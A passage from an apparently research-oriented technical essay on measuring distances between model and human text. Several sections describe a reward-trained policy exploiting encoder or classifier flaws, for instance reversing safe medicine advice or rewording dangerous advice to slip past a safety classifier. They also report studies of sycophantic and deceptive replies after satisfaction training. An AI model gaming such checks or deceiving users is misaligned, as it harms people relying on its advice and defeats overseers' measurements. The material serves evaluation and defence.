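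Encoders have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" might give stakes of 20% and 5%. Thirteen encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62% for numbers such as 0.8, but 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers and 50.6% for three-digit ones, the usual forms of a drug dose in milligrams. *TabEmbed* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen3-Embedding. Its similarity scores often had almost no correlation with whether a number met a condition such as "greater than 500".

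These number tests are stricter than necessary for comparing model and human text. An encoder can give "50 mg" and "500 mg" different vectors even if the vectors don't capture which number is larger, and a sample of human replies would show which dose people recommend. But the results suggest that the size of an error has little effect on the distance, so a tenfold overdose may change the distance about as much as a trivial change in the dose.

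### One dangerous sentence in a long reply

Michail and colleagues also edited one sentence within a longer passage. Accuracy was 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the edit was the same size. Their edits weren't designed to be dangerous, but a single harmful instruction in an otherwise sound reply poses the same problem.

Averaging explains some of this. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and a dangerous sentence of 20 tokens replaces a safe one. If the states of those 20 tokens move by a distance D and the others stay the same, the average moves by only D/20. In practice the other states also change, because they depend on the new sentence, but the dangerous sentence makes up only 5% of the average. A last-token vector might not change noticeably if the sentence comes early.

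Keeping the whole cloud of token states helps. In the same example, the W₂ distance between the two clouds can be as large as √0.05 · D, or 0.22D, which is more than four times the change in the average. But SOL's results also depend on the encoder. Shuffling 1% of the words raised squared SOL by 46% with GPT-2 Large, but by only 2% to 6% when Kornhardt and colleagues used the sentence encoders GTE, E5 and BGE. Training for similarity seems to have made these sentence encoders less responsive to small local changes, which is useful for ignoring typing errors but not for finding one changed dose. With another encoder, NeoBERT, SOL fell by 6% when the share of inserted markers rose from 20% to 50%.

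Embedding each sentence of a long reply separately would avoid the dilution, but each embedding would then leave out the context of the surrounding sentences. For example, "Take two with food" may be safe or dangerous depending on which medicine the previous sentence named.

### What a vector can hold and what distance picks out

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of different sets of documents a search can return depends on the dimension of the vectors. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, so that four texts lie on a line, and a search returns the two closest to a query. Those two are always next to each other on the line, so only three of the six possible pairs can be returned. More dimensions allow more combinations, though the number is always limited.

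This limit is less of an obstacle to measuring known hazards. One coordinate is enough to separate dangerous replies from safe ones, so a vector with 1,280 coordinates could in principle cover 1,280 hazards, one per coordinate, if someone listed the hazards and trained the encoder to separate them. The limit matters more when a single general-purpose encoder is expected to place texts near the right neighbours for every question anyone might later ask, including questions about unforeseen hazards.

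The result behind SOL's guarantee seems to suggest the opposite. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose proof Kornhardt and colleagues cite, showed that when training starts from random weights, a left-to-right language model gives every text its own last-token vector with probability 1. In principle, one could therefore recover the whole text from that vector, including every "not" and every dose.

A map can keep all this information and still produce useless distances. For example, turn each letter of a word into two digits, with a = 01 and z = 26, and write the digits after a decimal point. "Yes" becomes 0.250519, "yesterday" becomes 0.250519200518040125, and "sure" becomes 0.19211805. No two words share a number, so nothing is lost. But "yes" is less than a millionth from "yesterday" and about 0.06 from "sure", because the distance depends almost entirely on the first few letters. GPT-2's last-token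 vector has the opposite bias. It may differ for every possible opening of a text, but the distance depends mostly on the ending.

Embeddings can also encode negation even when similarity scores reflect it poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found this in the text encoder of a model that matches captions to images. Putting "not" in front of a concept clearly changed its vector, moving it by 31% of its length in a fairly similar direction whatever the concept was.

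Cao used this without retraining the encoders. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Cao calculated how much more each coordinate added, on average over many examples, to the similarity of paraphrases than to that of negated pairs, and gave more weight to the coordinates with the largest differences. The reweighted embeddings recognised negation significantly better. Cao recommends using them only for tasks where negation matters, because giving more weight to negation leaves less for topic, which an encoder also has to represent.

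*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrained encoders on examples written by a language model, covering negation and hedging ("might be", "is probably"). Either remedy handles only the distinctions in its examples, so an encoder corrected for "not" could still place "take one tablet" very close to "take ten tablets".

### Training a model against the distance

So far the model had no reason to exploit the encoder's mistakes. That changes if developers use the distance as a penalty in reward training. Suppose they maximise

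average reward − λ · W(Q, Q₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and d is the ground distance behind W. The definition of the distance leads directly to the best policy. Each unit of probability starts at some reference reply x and can move to any reply y, which costs λ · d(x, y) and changes the reward. The best policy therefore replaces each x with the reply y that has the highest value of

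reward(y) − λ · d(x, y).

This rule favours replies that gain a lot of reward for a small distance in the embedding. Suppose users like hearing that they can take their medicines together, so the flawed reward is 1 higher for "yes" than for "no". Suppose also that the embedding puts the two answers 0.35 apart, as gte-base did with the polar bear sentence and its negation. With λ = 2, reversing the advice adds a penalty of 0.70 but gains 1 in reward, so the policy reverses it every time. If the two answers were 0.60 apart, the penalty would be 1.20 and the policy would not reverse the advice. A fixed limit on the distance has a similar weakness. With a limit of 0.1, the policy could reverse 29% of its safe answers if the distance for each reversal is 0.35, but only 10% if it is 1.

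A policy can also exploit how researchers pool the replies. In their comparison with human ratings, Kornhardt and colleagues removed the prompts and compared all the continuations together, which is reasonable for judging fluency. Used as a training penalty, this pooled distance would let the model swap answers between questions. If half the users ask about a safe combination and half about a dangerous one, a model that gives each group the other's answer produces the same collection of replies, so the distance is zero even though every answer is wrong. Comparing replies separately for each prompt prevents this, but requires several human replies per prompt. Embedding the prompt and reply together requires fewer replies, but makes the text longer, so the crucial sentence is a smaller part of it.

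He and colleagues ran a small experiment close to this kind of optimisation. They attacked BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching each token's vector with the most similar one in the other text. Starting from a good translation, their program repeatedly made the deletion or replacement that lowered the score least, until it had changed a set share of the text. BERTScore barely fell, while several other measures dropped sharply. In one case, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight" slightly raised the score. The program often found such substitutions in numbers, articles and pronouns.

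The attack worked on one text at a time. When He and colleagues turned the changes it found into general rules, such as swapping pronouns, the rules failed to fool BERTScore across the whole dataset. A policy in reward training would have far more attempts and could learn which changes work for which prompts. But the changes would also have to raise its reward, and not every flaw in an encoder makes that possible. The experiment shows that exploitable flaws exist, but doesn't show how often training would find them.

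### Checks to run on an encoder first

The most direct check uses sets of three texts: an original reply T, a paraphrase P, and a reversal N that keeps most of the wording. The encoder passes if

cos(T, P) − cos(T, N) > 0.

The paraphrase should share few words with the original, because encoders tend to fail on such pairs. For "You can take these two medicines together", a good paraphrase is "It's fine to combine them", and a good reversal is "You can't take these two medicines together". *Sentence Smith* (2025) automates such edits for English. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part, such as the polarity of a verb or who acts on whom, and generates a new sentence from the graph. Hazards specific to the model's intended use, such as changed doses and missing warnings, need examples written for them.

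The share of failures is more informative than the average margin, because an optimised policy can exploit failures even when the average margin is large. If an encoder passes 300 randomly chosen sets without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on sets of that kind is below 1%. The smallest distance between a safe text and its dangerous reversal is also useful, because it gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L from the Wasserstein guarantee. If harm rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.35, L is at least 2.9.

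Researchers should then repeat the test inside full-length replies, with the edited sentence at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the distance depends strongly on position, they can switch to an encoder that reads in both directions. They can also replace 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of a human sample with dangerous replies. The distance should rise at each step, and even at 1% it should be clearly larger than the distance between two unaltered human samples.

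If the distance is used as a training penalty, these checks also need to be repeated on the policy's own replies during training, because training may lead the policy to produce kinds of text that were not in the original test. A second encoder that is not used in the penalty can help to detect this. If the penalised distance stays small while the second encoder's distance keeps growing, the policy may be exploiting the first encoder, and people should read the replies on which the two encoders disagree most.

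## Comparing rates of behaviour with classifiers

A researcher who knows which behaviours matter can use a classifier to label each text for them, rather than relying on an embedding to separate those behaviours. Researchers also train classifiers to guess whether a person or a model wrote a text, and use the accuracy of those guesses to estimate the distance between human and model text as a whole.

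### Guessing who wrote a text

Suppose a classifier receives human and model texts in equal numbers. The best possible rule is to guess "model" whenever Q(x) is larger than P(x), and "human" otherwise. This rule fails only when the less likely source wrote the text, so

lowest possible error = ½ Σ min[P(x), Q(x)] = (1 − TV)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance. The error is 50% when the two distributions are identical and zero when they have no text in common.

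In the medicine example, Q₁ only rewords its refusals, but its total variation distance from human replies is 0.5, so the best classifier identifies the source 75% of the time. Q₂ gives the dangerous answer six times as often as people do, but its distance is 0.05 and the best accuracy is 52.5%. The harmless model is much easier to detect, and it also had the larger KL.

If a classifier's accuracy on new texts is a, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, because no classifier can do better than the best possible one. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, because the classifier may be poor.

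Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each text, its probability P(x) in human writing and its probability Q(x) under the model. They based a score called HUSE on this result. They computed Q(x) from the model and replaced P(x) with the average of 20 crowd workers' ratings of how typical each sentence was. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. Each sentence becomes a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log probability under the model divided by its length. The classifier guesses a sentence's source from the 16 nearest points. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it makes no errors.

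One of their models wrote headlines for news stories. When they lowered its temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, the score based on the ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so the headlines looked almost human. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, meaning a classifier with both coordinates was right 87% of the time. At the lower temperature the model mostly produced its most probable wordings, and it would hardly ever produce some of the headlines that people wrote, such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Raters who judge one sentence at a time can't notice that such headlines are missing.

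HUSE is of little use for rare hazards. Each test used 100 human and 100 model sentences, so accuracy varies by about 3.5 percentage points by chance. The best possible classifier could beat guessing on Q₂ by only 2.5 points.

### Style is enough to tell them apart

A classifier's high accuracy may reflect only differences in style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple linear classifier on 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as how often a text uses the past tense. None of these features measures whether a text is true or dangerous. The classifier distinguished human from model text with 92.0% accuracy for how-to articles and 98.8% for conversation, so the total variation distance was at least 0.84 and 0.976, respectively.

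Nieth and colleagues used the classifier only in a side experiment. In their main comparison, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the same features in human and model text, separately for five registers, or varieties of language used in particular situations: conversation, research papers, how-to articles, fiction and news. Seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters wrote texts from a description of the situation, such as a paper's title and abstract, without seeing any of the human text. The researchers compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones, and also measured how far apart two human samples of that size usually are.

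Every model was further from the human sample than this in every register. The two Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. An average over all five registers would hide these differences between registers. Larger models were not reliably closer, and adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. In every register except conversation, features tended to vary less in the models' text than in people's. Nieth and colleagues point out that a text close to the human distribution may still be factually wrong.

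The distance estimated with a classifier also depends on the choice of classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) trained four detectors on text from 30 models and tested them on text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, in four kinds of writing that the training data did not include. Average accuracy over the human and model texts ranged from 56.9% to 81.2%. For the same texts, the lower bound on total variation is therefore 0.14 with the worst detector and 0.62 with the best. The best was a linear classifier that used 284 linguistic features. Longformer, a neural network that processes the whole text, was the most accurate on familiar kinds of text, at 90.9%, but its accuracy here was 71.7%. If detection gets easier from one version of a chatbot to the next, the chatbot's text may have become less like human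 text or more like the model text on which the detector was trained.

### Counting chosen behaviours

To learn about safety, researchers need labels that concern safety, such as dangerous advice, deception, flattery or refusal. A careful comparison has six steps:

1. Define each behaviour narrowly enough that people agree on it, before looking at any results.
2. Collect human and model replies to the same prompts and hide who wrote them.
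3. Run one classifier on all the replies, and give it any facts that the label depends on.
4. Have people label a random sample of replies from each source, including replies that the classifier did not flag, and calculate its error rates for each source separately.
5. Use these error rates to correct the two observed rates.
6. Report both rates for each behaviour, with their uncertainty, and a divergence between them.

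For a yes-or-no label with rate p among people and q for the model, the total variation distance is |q − p|, and KL(Q || P) is the two-term sum that appeared earlier in the bound on the probability of an event. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL of each source from the midpoint of the two. The three measures rank the same changes differently:

| Human rate | Model rate | Total variation | KL(Q \|\| P), nats | Jensen–Shannon, nats |
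|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 6% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

All three rows have the same total variation because the model and human rates differ by five percentage points in each. KL is much larger when the behaviour is rare among people, which helps to identify new behaviours, but it becomes infinite if the human sample contains no cases. The other two measures stay finite. None of the measures shows the direction of the change. In the last row the model gives dangerous advice less often than people do, so reporting a divergence without the two rates could make an improvement look like a hazard.

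*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people on a single label, whether a reply endorses what the user has done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more, which could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If it is relative, the models' rate was about 57% and the KL divergence is 0.07 nats. If it is in percentage points, the rate was 86% and the KL divergence is 0.47 nats. Publishing both rates would have resolved this. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the overall figure at 49%. The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side, which made up more than two thirds of a typical model's replies.

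Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had voted that they were. The models told the writers they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero only because of how the posts were chosen, so the infinite KL divergence means little. Individual commenters presumably disagreed with the vote sometimes.

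This label is useful for safety because Cheng and colleagues also tested how the behaviour it marks affects people. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, using either a version that flattered them or one that did not. Those who used the flattering version came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other version. No comparable experiment links a given rise in MAUVE or SOL to harm.

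### Before and after reward training

The same method can compare a policy with its reference model. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B before and after training for user satisfaction. The experiment varied whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told that it lacked the feature, or told neither. A language model classified each reply by whether it claimed that the feature was present, absent or uncertain. The last column gives the KL divergence from the distribution of these claims before training to the distribution after training, calculated from the published percentages.

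| What the assistant knew | Claimed "present" before training | After training | KL(Q \|\| Q₀), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 0.07 |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 0.94 |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 0.87 |

The divergence is small when the cheerful answer is true and more than ten times as large when it is false or unfounded. A classifier that recorded only the claim would give a single divergence of 0.41 nats for all the replies, and could not distinguish justified praise from deception.

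Rates still miss changes in how much harm each case does. Liang and colleagues also labelled paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after training, and the loss to the customer associated with each case rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well the purchase turned out. However, individual raters hardly agreed on labels of this kind, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic judge matched the raters' majority label 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority label is a weak standard when the raters are so divided.

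### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of dangerous replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves alone. The rate a researcher observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose people give dangerous advice in 1% of replies and a model does so in 6%, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

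| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 6% |
| Dangerous replies flagged | 0.90% | 5.40% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 4.95% | 4.70% |
| Observed rate | 5.85% | 10.10% |

With uncorrected labels, a sixfold rise looks like a 1.7-fold rise, and the KL falls from 0.059 to 0.014 nats. False alarms cause nearly all of this distortion because they make up 85% of the flagged human replies. The gap between the two rates shrinks much less, from 5 to 4.25 percentage points. It is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a similar comparison in drug discovery. Uncorrected labels therefore distort KL far more than they distort total variation.

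If the error rates are known, solving the equation for the true rate removes the distortion:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For people this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, and for the model (0.101 − 0.05)/0.85 = 6%. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

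When the behaviour is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If the researcher had estimated the specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the corrected human rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Estimating the specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 harmless replies with human labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. That study first narrowed the reports to a group in which 78% were real cases and applied the correction only to that group. A safety researcher could do the same with a broad first search for suspicious replies, but would have to check separately how many dangerous replies the search had missed.

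Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure it was meant to find in agents that carry out transactions. In one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing. Without human labels, a zero rate from such a judge puts no useful limit on the true failure rate.

The replies that people label should come from the same random sampling as the replies that the classifier measures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that if the classifier errs more often on high-risk content, error rates from a convenient set of easier examples will be wrong, and so will the correction that uses them.

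### Different mistakes on human and model text

So far we have assumed that the classifier has the same error rates on human and model text. That assumption is doubtful, given how strongly grammar alone separates the two. Suppose that people and the model both give dangerous advice 1% of the time, and that the classifier's sensitivity is 90% on both. Its specificity, however, is 95% on human replies and 90% on the model's, perhaps because the model writes long lists of warnings that mention dangerous things. The observed rates are then 5.85% for people and 10.8% for the model. Correcting both with the human error rates gives 1% and 6.8%, so the model wrongly appears to give dangerous advice almost seven times as often as people do.

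Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened this gap to 33 points, further from the true difference, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

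Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the rate in a random sample with human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust for how the full set differs from that sample. The adjustment shrinks as the classifier gets worse, so with a useless classifier the estimate rests on the human labels alone. For the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap. For a comparison between people and a model, the safest design is to label samples from both and use the classifier only to make the estimate more precise.

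Researchers often don't measure a classifier's error rates on human text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared peer reviews by scientists and by AI systems, using a model to judge whether two reviews made similar points. The labelled examples included no pairs of two human reviews, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

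*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) used a sentiment classifier to label relationships between characters in science-fiction stories. On average, about 83% of the relationships in GPT-4o's stories were positive, compared with 47% in human stories. The gap is so large that some of it is probably real. But the human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and the classifier may make different mistakes on old prose than on GPT-4o's.

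Training a model against the classifier creates this problem because it rewards any reply that the classifier passes, whether or not the reply is harmless. In the earlier example, suppose the model still gives dangerous advice 6% of the time, but has learned to word it so that the classifier catches only 20% of cases. The observed rate is then 5.9%, almost the same as the 5.85% for people. Developers who use a classifier in training therefore need a different one, or human labels, to measure the result.

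### Behaviours nobody thought to label

The main objection to this approach is that it covers only the behaviours someone chose to label. For example, a classifier for rude language would have found nothing wrong in Liang and colleagues' shopping test. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to standard evaluations in general, which miss surprising changes between versions of a model.

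One response is to use a very large set of labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a language model's hidden states from a small number of active features out of many thousands. A language model had described what each feature responds to. Any text, whether written by a human or a model, can be run through Llama 3.3 70B and the autoencoder to get a yes or no for each of 61,521 descriptions. The researchers subtracted each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in another, then had a language model summarise and check the largest differences. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Having a language model look for differences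 without the autoencoder cost two to eight times as much.

With so many labels, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would report about 3,000 differences even between two collections from the same source, so researchers have to confirm each one on new texts. The label set is also incomplete. About 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features have no description, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, removed many harmful features. A comparison with this label set could therefore miss dangerous content.

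A language model can also propose the labels. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users, had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed, and grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts and compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. In the first test, one of the two models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that this model gave harmful advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs. Only the language-model method detected that the model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

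Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They found real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but missed the assumption itself, which the model never stated and few of the prompts could have revealed. Tools that compare internal states might have found it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, for example, describes a 2026 method that searches for features present in one model and absent from another, even when the two have different designs. But such tools can only compare models with each other, because human writers have no hidden states to examine.

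Kempf and colleagues also tried to discover differences between two models by looking at the tokens where their probabilities diverged most, but these differences mostly concerned formatting. A limit on KL divergence restricts even behaviours that nobody has named, which labels can't do. However, researchers estimate KL from replies to particular prompts, so the estimate also misses any behaviour that appears only on other prompts.

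## Sampling error and the choice of human reference

Two samples of human writing always differ a little, so a distance of 0.06 between model and human text could reflect a large difference or just the ordinary variation between human samples.

### Comparing people with people

The simplest way to find out is to split a human sample in half:

1. Collect at least twice as many human texts as the comparison needs.
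2. Divide them at random into two sets, each as large as the model's sample.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets, with the same embedding and settings as for the model.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, perhaps 2,000 times, and note the range that holds the middle 95% of the distances.
5. Compute the distance from the model's sample to a human set of the same size, and compare it with that range.

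The sample sizes must match because small samples differ more by chance, and because some scores, such as MAUVE, change with sample size. When Nieth and colleagues compared human samples with each other, the distance fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts, and only slowly after that. At 600 texts, the upper end of the human range for MMD² was about 0.0025 in every register. The range lies above zero because their estimator also compares each text with itself.

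Some social scientists now have language models answer questionnaires in place of people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used split halves to judge these simulated answers. For each of 85 real participants, Cummins had models predict the answers in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much it was told about the person, and whether it saw the questions together or separately. One questionnaire measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. Cummins rescaled its scores from a range of 6 to 36 to a range of 0 to 1 before computing Wasserstein distances.

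| Questionnaire | Two halves of the human sample | Average over model set-ups | Middle 95% of model set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings about two ethnic groups | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

On the original scale for belief in a just world, 0.05 corresponds to 1.5 points and 0.36 to almost 11. An analyst could therefore have put the simulated answers inside the normal human range or far outside it by choosing a different set-up, and could easily have defended most of the choices. A good fit on one questionnaire did not predict a good fit on the other.

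These answers are numbers on a single scale. With free text, the analyst would also have to choose an embedding. The human range is slightly too wide, because each half held only 42 or 43 people, while Cummins compared the simulated answers with all 85. Chance differences shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so two full samples of 85 would probably have differed by about 0.035.

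Trying many set-ups and reporting the best makes a model look more human than it is. Cummins also repeatedly split the participants in half and used one half to predict the correlation between the two questionnaires in the other. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one model set-up predicted this correlation better than the human half did, although on average only 45.4% of the set-ups did. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the set-up before they see any distances, or by reporting the results for every set-up they tried.

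### The permutation test

Split halves show how large a distance is by human standards. A permutation test asks whether there is any evidence of a difference at all:

1. Compute the distance between the human and model samples.
2. Pool all the texts, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes, ignoring who wrote them.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
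5. Find the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If people and the model write alike, the labels "human" and "model" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give distances similar to the observed one. Suppose three human texts have the values 1, 2 and 3 on some scale and three model texts have 4, 5 and 6. The W₁ distance is 3. There are 20 ways to split six texts into two labelled sets of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a distance that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so three texts per set are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even when the sets are completely separated.

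The shuffling has to match how the researchers collected the texts. If people and the model answered the same prompts, labels should be swapped only between answers to the same prompt. If each person wrote ten texts, those ten should share a label in every shuffle, because they resemble one another and aren't independent observations.

Grammar alone separates current models from people so well that a test with a few hundred texts will nearly always find a difference. A small p-value doesn't mean that the difference is large, so the split-half range is more informative for comparisons with people. Permutation tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a model, which may not differ.

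### Detecting small shifts between models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that customers can use to check whether a company is running the language model it promised them. A company might cut costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its parameters with less precision. It might also add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text identifiable.

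The test compares replies from the company with replies from a trusted copy, using MMD with a simple kernel that counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. In the main experiment, 25 prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages in five languages. Gao and colleagues drew an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source, or 250 replies per source, each at most 50 tokens long. Because they could sample the trusted copy as often as they liked, they estimated how much MMD varies by chance by comparing the copy with itself 1,000 times. Permutation tests gave the same trends.

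With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the median power across the kinds of change was 77.4%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. The median hides a wide spread:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

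A power of 6% or 8% is barely above the false-alarm rate, so passing this test doesn't show that two models are the same. But the test did detect fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had trained on 1,000 examples just once, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used a stricter version to audit 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and 11 failed.

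A developer could use the same test to check whether a policy has moved from its reference model on prompts that training was not supposed to affect, but it would not show whether the movement was harmful. It could also miss a change in meaning, because the kernel uses only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "very safe" half the time and "not toxic" half the time, and another answers "very toxic" and "not safe" equally often. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the true MMD is zero, even though their answers have opposite meanings.

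*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test by Zhu and colleagues that checks how highly the reference model ranks the other model's output among about 100 of the reference model's own replies. The test needs the reference model's probabilities, so people can't serve as the reference.

### Which people, writing what

Comparing two halves of one collection of human texts measures variation within that collection. It doesn't show how much the distance between model and human text would change with a different collection, and that change can be much larger.

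El Attar and colleagues measured Wasserstein distances between ten kinds of human text, using the features that best distinguished them. Short stories, technology news summaries and descriptions of everyday events were far from the other kinds, while opinion posts, restaurant reviews and BBC news were closer together. Most of the large gaps came from features that depend on length, such as the number of words or syllables. Leaving the everyday events, the news summaries or one of the story collections out of an AI-text detector's training data lowered its F1 score on the missing kind by more than 20 points. A model's text could therefore seem unlike human text only because the two differ in genre, as news reports and stories do.

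Whether the human text was edited also matters. In Nieth and colleagues' study, the human ranges for recorded conversation and how-to articles were about equally narrow, but the models were generally many times further from people in conversation than in how-to articles. The models' invented conversations had fewer of the features typical of involved speech, such as contractions and first-person pronouns. A researcher who used only edited prose as the reference would miss most of this gap.

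The expertise of the human reference writers can change the direction of a result. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, studied 1,619 reports from one introductory statistics course between 2021 and 2025, with the same choice of assignments throughout. After chatbots became common, the students' style moved closer to that of four language models, especially in the first and last fifths of the reports, but also closer to that of published statisticians. The later students had therefore moved away from human writing if the reference is earlier students, but closer to it if the reference is experts.

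For medical advice, the choice of human reference matters for safety, because a model that answers like a careful doctor is far from the average forum post, while one that repeats popular mistakes is close to it. Clinicians are the better reference for what the advice should be, but a study may also need the public, which is the better reference for whether the model adds to the harm that people already do to one another.

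### Human text that people did not write alone

Recent collections of "human" text contain a good deal of AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of the two detectors it used. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links from other sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial sites.

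Collecting new text from paid participants doesn't solve the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had gathered free-text answers online, and 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted using a model for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 people who answered the paper's own survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

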